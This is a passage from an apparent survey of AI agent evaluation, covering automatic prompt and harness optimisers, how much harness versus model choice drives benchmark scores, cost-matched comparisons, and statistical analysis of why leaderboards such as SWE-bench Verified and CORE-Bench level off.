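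Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi attribute RELAI-VCL's result to its rule against breaking solved tasks. The experiment can't isolate the rule's effect, because RELAI-VCL could also edit more of the harness, whereas GEPA changed only the prompt and Meta-Harness only the code. A fair test would compare RELAI-VCL with and without the rule over several searches. Meta-Harness's decline in the second round may also be weak evidence about editing code. Every new candidate did worse than the existing harness, so a rule to keep the old harness in such cases would have prevented the decline.

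Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL both made general changes in the first round. Meta-Harness improved how the agent detects finished commands and handles badly formed tool calls. RELAI-VCL added a check before the agent finishes, which includes looking for the task's test scripts. That check could help throughout Terminal-Bench but be of little use in work without test scripts.

### A simpler optimiser and the value of detailed feedback

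Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, asked whether an optimiser needs GEPA's elaborate search. Their alternative, ReAPO, is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools (a ReAct loop). It runs the target agent on the training tasks, examines the worst failures, edits the prompts and tries again. After five or six rounds, it returns the prompts with the best training score. Everyone on the team works for UiPath, which sells agent products.

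One experiment compared ReAPO with GEPA on six public benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 Mini as both the optimiser and the model under test. Their intervals largely overlapped on five benchmarks, and GEPA was ahead on the other. ReAPO needed 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer runs, and its searches cost about $17 in total, compared with about $65 for GEPA's.

Dumitrescu and colleagues evaluated each prompt five times to show how much a single evaluation can mislead. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, GEPA's interval on AIME, a small set of competition mathematics problems, ran from 40.7% to 50.7%. Even these intervals are probably too narrow for comparing methods, because they leave out variation between searches. For the main comparison, the team took GEPA's finished prompts from its developers and did not repeat the search. In the deep-research experiment, three searches from the same starting prompts had test gains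 between 0.079 and 0.130.

The differences were larger on five business tasks, where GPT-5 was both the optimiser and the agent. ReAPO beat GEPA by 4.1 points on database queries. The table shows the test scores on the other four tasks.

| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim history | 57.3% | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| Routing of support requests | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
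| Scheduling of meetings | 44.0% | 70.0% | 85.9% |
| Product questions | 83.7% | 73.3% | 92.6% |

On product questions, GEPA's prompt scored 10.4 points lower than the original prompt, and the intervals did not overlap. Both optimisers chose their final prompts by their scores on the training tasks, so neither had a separate check that could have caught the drop.

ReAPO fell behind on insurance claims because an early revision had the agent give its answer as plain text instead of through the submission tool. Affected runs ended without a scored answer, and every later revision kept the mistake. GEPA's extra complexity is useful here because it can recover from such errors by going back to another candidate in its Pareto set.

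Dumitrescu and colleagues also ran ReAPO with only the total score after each round, without the records of individual failures. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the optimiser, the score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, dropped from 68.5% to 39.3% because ReAPO never improved on the original prompt. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, the loss on four public benchmarks was at most 2 points. But on the scheduling task, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the agent, the score fell from 71.1% to 36.1%, below the original prompt's 51.4%.

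They suspect that GPT-5 had learned about the public benchmarks in training and so could write good prompts for them without being shown any failures. It may also have learned general advice for common types of question. If they are right about the benchmarks, results on a held-out set from a public benchmark can overstate how well an optimiser would do on a company's own tasks.

Lumer and colleagues found a similar effect with GEPA. When the reflector received separate feedback on links, relevance and factual support, the mean gain on 120 test tasks was 0.075. When it received one combined number, there was a mean loss of 0.021. They ran only two searches per version, and one of the searches with the combined number found no improvement and kept the original prompts. The loss therefore comes from a single search and is weak evidence that such feedback does harm. Together, though, the two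 studies are fairly strong evidence that optimisers need feedback that identifies what went wrong, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

### When the optimiser can change the whole harness

Optimisers that edit code as well as prompts have more room to improve an agent, and their gains depend heavily on the starting harness. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models improve the same minimal harness, which contained only a command-line tool and a way to submit an answer. The models could study results on 160 visible tasks, and the final test used 448 hidden ones. The same model ran inside the harness throughout.

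The best optimiser, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the hidden score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a harness built by people. But the overall score averages five source benchmarks, and about four-fifths of the gain came from the two that test searching for information, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. On office work, it rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. This fits the earlier finding that changing the harness helps most when something essential was missing. Some optimisers found good designs early and made them worse in later rounds.

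Huang and colleagues also chose tasks on which scores depend on the harness. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 harnesses, removed 397 on which better harnesses scored no higher, and favoured the remaining tasks that were most sensitive to the harness. This makes the benchmark good for comparing optimisers, but the same optimisation would probably raise scores less on the original benchmarks.

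Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, likewise found that weak starting harnesses improved far more than strong ones. They report each gain as a share of the possible improvement,

g = (final − start) / (1 − start),

measured on hidden tasks. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about business documents, the best optimiser averaged a gain of 0.67. From a start of 34.1%, that means a score of about 78%, above the best of five ready-made harnesses at 73.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best average gain of 0.28 raised the score from 24.1% to about 45%, while OpenCode, a ready-made harness, scored 60.7% without any tuning. An impressive gain over a deliberately simple harness may thus be worth less than switching to an existing one.

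A benchmark can also leave little room for a better harness to raise the score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested an automatic method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose a harness and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the test score was 63.2% both before and after the search. They call this severe overfitting. But in a related experiment on all 89 tasks, where the search could see the test results, the method raised the single-attempt score by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain for overfitting to remove. The more likely explanation, which they also offer, seems to be that on this benchmark a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve.

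They also used a similar number of runs to test repeated attempts. The agent tried each task five times and picked the best attempt by its own judgement, without access to the tests. This raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the automatically improved harness scored 67.4%. An optimiser's gain is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the gain from using the same number of runs for repeated attempts.

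Other experiments did find that gains carried over to new tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports that harnesses evolved around the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B improved results on held-out tasks from all seven benchmarks tested, including Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness tuned on three system-optimisation tasks also helped on other system-optimisation tasks and with another model, but not clearly on unrelated tasks. Even whole harnesses can therefore improve results on held-out tasks, but the gains seem to depend on how much the starting agent lacked and how closely the new tasks resemble those used for tuning.

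### ACE on a varied set of tasks

ACE's playbook can help only if lessons from one task are useful on another. In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) studied agents that attempt each task once and build up experience as they go. AppWorld suits this approach because its tasks are related and use the same interfaces. Toolathlon, another tool-use benchmark, is harder and more varied, and ACE did not consistently outperform agents that did not adapt on it.

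Hu tested two versions of an optimiser that kept its own memory across tasks on AppWorld, and neither reliably beat the ordinary ACE-style method. With a smaller model, the optimiser with memory produced a much larger playbook and did worse.

*To Optimize or Not to Optimize* (Zhao and Li, 2026) compared 23 methods of preparing an agent's input, including ACE. It likewise found that results depended on the setting, as the best method changed with the benchmark and the model. In a closer comparison of five of the methods, most tasks had the same outcome with and without the method.

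The Toolathlon experiment did not show why ACE failed to help, so Hu used an automated procedure to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and 35 also involved real mistakes by the agent. Hu chose these tasks for their high failure rate, so they do not show how common faults are in Toolathlon as a whole. But an optimiser learns mostly from failures. If a faulty task rejects correct work, the optimiser may add a prompt rule to prevent a mistake the agent never made.

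## The same model in different harnesses

An optimiser's gain depends heavily on the starting harness, so it helps to know how much scores differ between existing harnesses. Testing one model isn't enough, because a harness that suits one model may not suit another. Evaluators therefore use a crossed design, running each of several models in several harnesses on the same tasks.

### Model effect, harness effect and interaction

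The scores below come from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compares general-purpose harnesses on 350 real software issues. Of the seven harnesses tested, Hermes Agent scored highest and GenericAgent lowest.

| Model | Hermes Agent | GenericAgent | Harness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.7% | 71.5% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 62.8% | 38.5% | 24.3 points |
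| Model gap | 18.9 points | 33.0 points | |

The model effect is the gap between the models, averaged over the harnesses, which here is about 26 points. The harness effect is the gap between the harnesses, averaged over the models, or about 17 points. The interaction is the amount by which the harness gap changes from one model to the other:

[B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)] − [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₁, H₂)] = 24.3 − 10.2 = 14.1 points,

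where M₁ is the DeepSeek model, M₂ the Qwen model, H₁ Hermes Agent and H₂ GenericAgent. With no interaction, one could measure a harness's advantage on one model and expect the same advantage on another. Here that would be badly wrong, so any statement of what Hermes Agent adds has to name the model.

Part of the difference between two models' gains can come from the percentage scale, since a model that already scores 70% has less room to gain than one that scores 40%. Comparing odds (successes per failure) allows for this. Switching from GenericAgent to Hermes Agent multiplies the odds of success by 1.8 for the DeepSeek model and by 2.7 for the Qwen model, so the weaker model still gains more.

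### Holding everything but the harness fixed

Zheng and colleagues ran each of the seven harnesses with three models, three times on all 350 tasks. Every agent received the same task prompt and the same container, had an hour per task, and could use the network only to reach its model. Each harness kept its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule, because the experiment compared these.

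The way patches were collected affected scores more than any choice of harness. In a preliminary test, the model GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks in a harness called OpenClaw when it had to write out its patch as text. The grader could not apply 69.1% of the patches because of errors such as wrong line numbers, so this score mostly measured how well the model could write the patch format. The same model and harness solved 71.2% when the agent edited the files directly and the test program extracted the changes.

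Without this problem, the gap between the best and worst harness was 10.2 points for GLM 5.1 and for the DeepSeek model, and 24.3 points for the Qwen model. Hermes Agent scored highest with all three models. All seven harnesses ranked the models in the same order, so the interaction between model and harness changed the size of the gaps but not which model scored best.

One of the seven was a version of GenericAgent rewritten by Meta-Harness, the code-editing optimiser described earlier. It scored 3 to 7 points higher than the original. But the optimiser had used feedback from the same 350 tasks, so Zheng and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as fair.

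### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Claw-SWE-Bench covers only software repair. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues report that before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of its nine models in a common harness on only two of these benchmarks.

HAL gives every agent its task and collects its answer through the same small interface. Shared software starts each run in an isolated environment, enforces time limits, counts tokens and applies the benchmark's grader. For most benchmarks, the team ran all the models in one harness built for that kind of task, which is good for comparing models. Despite the 21,730 runs, the main analysis compares harnesses on only three benchmarks.

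On two of those benchmarks, the team compared a specialised harness with a general one that had the same basic tools on every benchmark. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. If the two harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent, the specialised one would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time, so the evidence that it is better is stronger for SWE-bench.

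On the third benchmark, Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, the better harness depended on the model. Claude models scored higher in Browser-Use, which automates a web browser, and OpenAI models scored higher in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Testing in only one of these harnesses would have favored one company's models.

Kapoor and colleagues also give an example of how harnesses affect cost. On this benchmark, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and scored within two points of it on accuracy. The harness is responsible for only part of this ninefold difference, because the runs also used different models and Claude Sonnet 4 has higher token prices.

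Keeping the model fixed is also hard. During the HAL project, one company replaced its version of DeepSeek R1 with a newer one under the same name. Another service could, by default, run the same model at different numerical precision from one call to the next. Most HAL configurations also ran only once because of the expense, so small gaps between harnesses on the leaderboard are weak evidence of a real difference.

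### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent must install the software it needs, run the code and answer questions about the results. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the benchmark's 45 tasks in CORE-Agent, which was HAL's standard harness for them.

In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that the same model did far better in Claude Code. The team confirmed a score of 78%, as it reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. It then checked the answers by hand and, on eight tasks, accepted correct answers that the grader had rejected because of tiny rounding differences or ambiguous questions. It also removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

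The benchmark turned out to be nearly solved, although the best agent had recently scored only 51%. Changing the harness raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, from 42% to 78%, and the corrections raised it another 17 points, to 95%. The announcement gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so the 42% and the 95% are not directly comparable.

Other Claude models responded differently to the same change of harness, before any correction of the grading:

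| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Its drop was only about four tasks and could be noise, but Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to luck. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

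A follow-up, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on both. Members of the team corrected or removed faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. They then ran three models in CORE-Agent, in the open-source harness OpenCode, and in the harness made by each model's developer.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
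| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.6 got every task right in CORE-Agent, which is evidence against the idea that detailed instructions hinder strong models. It got three fewer right in Claude Code, which is weaker evidence against the idea that tuning to Claude Code is decisive. Reasoning settings also vary within the table, so small gaps are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and OpenAI's Codex, and the 44-point gap between its scores is far too large to be noise.

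Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 also shrank, from 36 points on the old tasks to under 8 points, or three tasks, on the new ones. The reason is unclear because the tasks and grading changed between the two tests, and details of the harnesses may have changed too. But the claim that a better harness doubled the model's score holds only for the first version of the test.

Nadgir and colleagues examined the run records to find out why GPT-5.4 did so badly in CORE-Agent. The model read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex runs. It often did this after abandoning the paper's code, and such attempts succeeded only about half the time. Across all harnesses, agents that repaired the specific fault in a paper's code succeeded in 95% of cases, while those that rewrote the code succeeded in 68%. Codex runs used direct repairs 82% of the time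 and CORE-Agent runs 49%. These are correlations, and harder papers may force more rewrites, but the difference in success rates was similar on the 26 papers where agents had tried both approaches.

A model can also get the same score in two harnesses while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Picking the best harness for each task after the fact would give both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a score of 100%. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness are "not cleanly separable". They infer that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve. That is plausible, but three attempts in the same harness would also solve more tasks than one, and the experiment did not compare harnesses against repeated attempts.

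### Gaps on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard

Terminal-Bench provides a more controlled comparison. For version 2.1, its team ran several models both in Terminus 2, a simple harness that gives every model only a terminal, and in the harness made by each model's developer. The figures are from a mid-2026 copy of the leaderboard. The 83.8% quoted earlier for Fable 5 in Claude Code is from another copy.

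| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 |
| Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% | +4.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% | −8.1 |

Each score has a published margin of error of 2 to 3 points. When these margins are combined, only the differences for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro are larger than chance would easily explain. The older of the two Gemini models leads the newer one by 4 points in Terminus 2 but trails it by 4 in Google's own harness.

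The gaps are wider on version 2.0, which accepted entries from outside teams. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a copy of the version 2.0 leaderboard, lists GPT-5.5 at 84.7%, 83.1% and 82.2% in three harnesses. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard* (2026), the same model scored 73.2% in Terminus 2, 11.5 points below the highest of those three scores.

Selection and tuning can inflate those 11.5 points, so they don't measure the value of better prompt wording. Teams choose whether to enter, and few would publish a harness that does worse than the free one. They can also tune on the 89 public tasks, as LangChain did. Websites that reuse the data may select again. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, for example, lists only the best agent for each model on its leaderboard.

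The harnesses also differ in their tools and in how much work they make the model do. Epoch AI notes that some set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an outside evaluator cannot see or correct. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Terminal-Bench leaderboard lacks HAL's detailed record of what each run cost, so readers cannot tell which entries cost more. Different organisations ran the entries, and some of the 28 tasks later repaired had time or memory limits that could penalise one harness more than another. Wording therefore accounts for only part of the gap, and readers cannot work out how much from the leaderboard.

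### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Gaps of 36 and 44 points on CORE-Bench make it tempting to say that the harness matters more than the model. Whether this is true depends on which models and harnesses one compares, as the Claw-SWE-Bench scores show. An analysis of variance splits the spread of such a grid of scores into a part due to the models, a part due to the harnesses and a remainder, which contains the interaction and noise. Applied to the 21 published averages, and then to smaller selections of them, it gives these shares:

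| Scores included | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models, all seven harnesses | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| Without Qwen 3.6-flash | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| Without GenericAgent and its rewritten version | 91% | 6% | 3% |

Leaving out the weakest model almost doubles the harness's share, while leaving out the weakest harness and its descendant instead cuts it to a third of its original value. The harness may well matter more to someone choosing between two closely matched models, but the model will matter more to someone choosing between good harnesses for a wide range of models.

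*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim on a much larger set of results, 29,923 HAL runs covering 13 harnesses and 54 models, with each reasoning setting counted as a separate model. Its statistical model treats the log-odds of solving a task as a sum of effects for the model, the harness, the task and the combinations of these. Across all nine benchmarks, the probability that models vary more than harnesses was about 50%. Most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses, so this figure reflects too little data to tell which effect is larger, not evidence that the two matter equally.

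The evidence about individual tasks was somewhat better, giving an 84% probability that changing the harness affects which tasks an agent solves more than changing the model does. This supports the inference that Nadgir and colleagues drew from 12 differing outcomes.

Hardy and colleagues also asked whether two harnesses would rank the same models alike. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is

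ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_TM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_TM/n + σ²_MH + σ²_e/n).

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_TM is the variance from different models doing better on different tasks, σ²_MH is the variance of the interaction between model and harness, σ²_e is the remaining noise and n is the number of tasks. A value of 1 means the harnesses agree perfectly. The harness effect itself doesn't appear, because a harness that raised every model's log-odds equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

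The estimates run from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online Mind2Web estimate fits the split between Claude and OpenAI models described above, but its 95% interval is very wide, from 0.004 to 0.58. The CORE-Bench Hard estimate is surprisingly high, given how sharply some models changed places on CORE-Bench, but it covers 34 models of very different strengths. Harnesses can agree on most of such a ranking and still disagree about a few models near the top.

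With the harnesses that HAL used, adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking models rather than complete systems requires testing them in more harnesses.

### Comparing harnesses at equal cost

A harness can also score higher by spending more on model calls. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) re-examined agents that had led a benchmark of short programming problems. Simple baselines, such as calling the model again when its program failed the example tests, matched the elaborate agents at much lower cost. The paper recommended plotting accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both.

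On Claw-SWE-Bench, one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over the 350 tasks cost $12 in GenericAgent, $36 in Hermes Agent and $99 in a harness called ZeroClaw, which scored 76.1%. ZeroClaw is a poor choice for this model, since Hermes Agent solved more tasks for about a third of the price. GenericAgent and Hermes Agent are both on the cost-score frontier. Hermes Agent solved about 36 more tasks than GenericAgent for $24 more, so the choice between them depends on whether each additional solved task is worth about 67 cents.

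An equal-cost comparison would spend $36 on each harness. GenericAgent could then try every task three times and submit the attempt it judged best. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, so the 10-point gap may overstate the advantage Hermes Agent would have at the same budget. Extra spending does not explain all the differences between harnesses, though. With GLM 5.1, the most expensive harness cost $525 and solved fewer tasks than Hermes Agent, which cost $389.

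Compute-equivalent gain is a different way to put a harness gain in context. Davidson and colleagues introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Let S(C, H) be the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C and run in harness H. The compute-equivalent gain of changing H to H′ is the factor c for which

S(cC, H) = S(C, H′).

Suppose that ten times as much training compute raises a score by 20 points, and that a new harness raises it by 10. If the score rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, the harness helps as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(10/20), or about 3.2. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they surveyed, which included prompts, tools and harnesses, helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

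The measure is useful because it puts different kinds of improvement on one scale, but it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which outsiders rarely have. The gain can also differ between models, so a harness that adds 24 points to one model's score and 10 to another's has no single compute-equivalent gain. And since the factor c counts only training compute, a harness can reach a high c by using far more compute in every run.

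### Whether harness gains shrink as models improve

A stronger model might need less help from its harness, and several results from 2026 point that way. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, reports scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on a harder coding benchmark. Switching the harness from Terminus 2 to Codex raised the full model's score from 50.5% to 54.7%, the mini version's from 38.3% to 50.7%, and the nano version's from 37.4% to 52.1%, which put nano ahead of mini. This is fairly good evidence, because the models belong to one family and no score is near the ceiling.

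The gap in SWE-bench Verified scores between a minimal harness and the developer's own has also narrowed with newer models. In figures collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the gap was 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The trend is only suggestive, because the scores come from different sources and Gemini 3 Pro is from a different company than the other two models.

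Evaluators found no gain from specialised harnesses for some strong models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two products with the simpler harnesses that METR, an evaluation organisation, uses by default. The comparison used each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did better than the default. On the original CORE-Bench, however, Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points.

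On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 5.2-point gap between harnesses for GPT-5.5 nearly disappears for its successor. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in September 2026 and 87.3% in Terminus 2 on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* (2026) in October. However, different organisations ran the two tests, and the leading models now score so close together that the benchmark may no longer show a difference between harnesses.

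CORE-Bench is the main counterexample. On its first version, Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 much more than the older models, and on the corrected version GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent. Most likely, strong models gain little from replacing one sound harness with another, at least on familiar coding tasks, but a badly matched harness can still hide most of what they can do. A low score in a single harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, even when the model is new and the harness has worked well for others.

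## Why scores on public leaderboards level off

Scores on a leaderboard can level off while models are still improving, or while developers could still get more from their prompts. The top score on CORE-Bench, for example, went from 51% to 95% mostly because of a new harness and a corrected grader. There are at least five reasons why scores level off, and the results for individual tasks often help to tell them apart.

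| Cause | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Agents already solve every solvable task | Leaders pass the same tasks and fail the same few, and stronger models add nothing |
| Some tasks are wrong or impossible | Correct work fails on the same tasks whichever model does it, and scores jump after repairs |
| Pass/fail grading is too coarse | Leaders tie, although a finer measure of the same runs separates them |
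| A fixed model has reached its limit | Different prompts stop at the same tasks, and a stronger model solves them |
| Developers have lost interest | New entries stop, while developers report higher scores elsewhere |

SvelteBench, a coding test that doesn't use agents, has almost nothing left to solve, with 31 of the 246 models on its leaderboard scoring 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 93.3%, below the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the remaining differences are a poor guide to ability. In the AssetOpsBench competition, planning scores probably stopped rising at 72.73% because every team had to use the same model. Several causes can also combine, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

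### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues looked for general patterns in 60 text-based benchmarks, from knowledge questions to coding and some agent tasks. They drew candidates from 61 reports by large AI developers and from widely cited papers, kept those with usable leaderboards, and added others to test particular hypotheses. They judge saturation, as explained earlier, by the gap between the best and fifth-best models, which their index turns into a number between 0 and 1:

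S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

R is that gap measured in standard errors. A tie gives S = 1, and a gap of two standard errors gives S = 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, meaning a gap of about 0.6 standard errors or less. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were saturated by that standard, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on their decision to replace the number of tasks with its square root in the standard error. For a benchmark with 500 tasks and scores near 80%, this raises the standard error from 2.5 points to 12, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated even if 7 points separate the first and fifth models. When they used the actual number of tasks, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band,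 out of five bands. The ordering is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of age was modest, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise for a fixed target, but models also get stronger as a benchmark ages, and their data cannot separate the two explanations. The number of tasks is linked to saturation partly because the formula for the index includes it.

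Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and hidden test sets, and they reject the common assumption that hidden test sets delay it. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden test sets. If hiding the tests made no difference, there would still be about a 7% chance that all four escaped high saturation, so even that result would have been weak evidence that hiding them helps. The study does not support the assumption, but it is too small to refute it. Stronger models can still solve hidden tasks, even if hiding them prevents developers from tuning to them.

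Multiple-choice benchmarks saturated about as often as those with open answers, and benchmarks built from templates about as often as those that weren't. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is the most useful lead for benchmark designers, though age still complicates the comparison.

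### How close the leaders on SWE-bench Verified are

SWE-bench publishes whether each agent solved each task, so outsiders can check whether agents with equal scores solved the same tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed 134 entries on the Verified leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed only on the other 164. The top two each solved 396 tasks, and only 36 tasks were solved by one but not the other.

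To compare two agents, let b be the number of tasks that only the first solves and c the number that only the second solves. Tasks on which they agree drop out. The difference is significant at the 5% level if, approximately,

|b − c| ≥ 1.96 √(b + c).

Neighbouring entries in the top 30 typically had different results on 61 tasks, so one would need to lead the other by about 15 tasks, or 3 points, for the difference to be statistically significant. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs passed an exact version of the significance test. Removing the tasks that the leaders all pass or all fail does not help, because the test already excludes tasks on which a pair has the same result. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the spread of the top 30 widened from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair differed significantly.

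Between them, the top ten agents solved 449 of the 500 tasks, so the leaders hadn't run out of solvable tasks. The other 51 aren't all faulty. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators had estimated that a third of the 51 would take a developer more than an hour. Of 285 solved tasks, they had rated about half at under 15 minutes. They had also rated about seven of the unsolved tasks at under 15 minutes, and those are more likely to be faulty.

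Errors in the tests add to the uncertainty. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) rechecked passing patches with stricter tests from another project. These tests rejected 17.7% of the passing patches from the median agent in the top 30, and between 10.8% and 23.2% across agents. Beyond sampling noise, the inflation from wrongly passed patches varied between agents by about 2 points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

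Correcting the verdicts with better tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The order of neighbours was noise both before and after the correction. The correction did help with larger differences, cutting the group statistically tied with the leader from 23 agents to five.

Comparing benchmarks can also show when one is becoming less useful for ranking models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected scores for 34 models from 10 developers. The top five models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other on that benchmark, but their scores spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Amin proposes switching benchmarks when the ratio of the first spread to the second falls below 0.2, and here it was 0.14.

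That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because choosing the five best coding models guarantees that their coding scores are close. Developers also reported most of the scores themselves, using different harnesses. The gap then widened when Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released in April 2026 after Amin had finalized the main dataset, scored 87.6%, almost 7 points above the previous best. A near-tie shows that a benchmark cannot rank the current leaders, but the next model may still score much higher.

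### Giving credit beyond the pass mark

On some benchmarks, pass/fail grading discards measured differences between agents. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests that have no perfect answer, so entrants compete to find the best solution they can. Its official score separates the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass/fail, counting a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all of the top ten were statistically tied. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but the pass/fail scores didn't show by how much.

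The usual remedy is to raise the pass mark, but a single pass mark separates models only within a limited range of ability. When a run had to match the contest winner to pass, the newer top ten split into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues propose a clipped log-ratio score instead:

s = G · min( 3, max( 0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base) ) ).

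G is 1 if the work is valid and 0 if it isn't. J is the measured quality of the work, J_base is the quality of a weak baseline, and J_ref is the quality of a strong reference solution. The score is 0 at or below the baseline and 1 at the reference, and it can't exceed 3.

Suppose the task is to speed up a program that takes 80 seconds, and an expert has cut that to 20. If J is the speed-up, J_base is 1 and J_ref is 4.

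| New running time | Speed-up | Pass/fail at the expert's level | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 1 | 1 |
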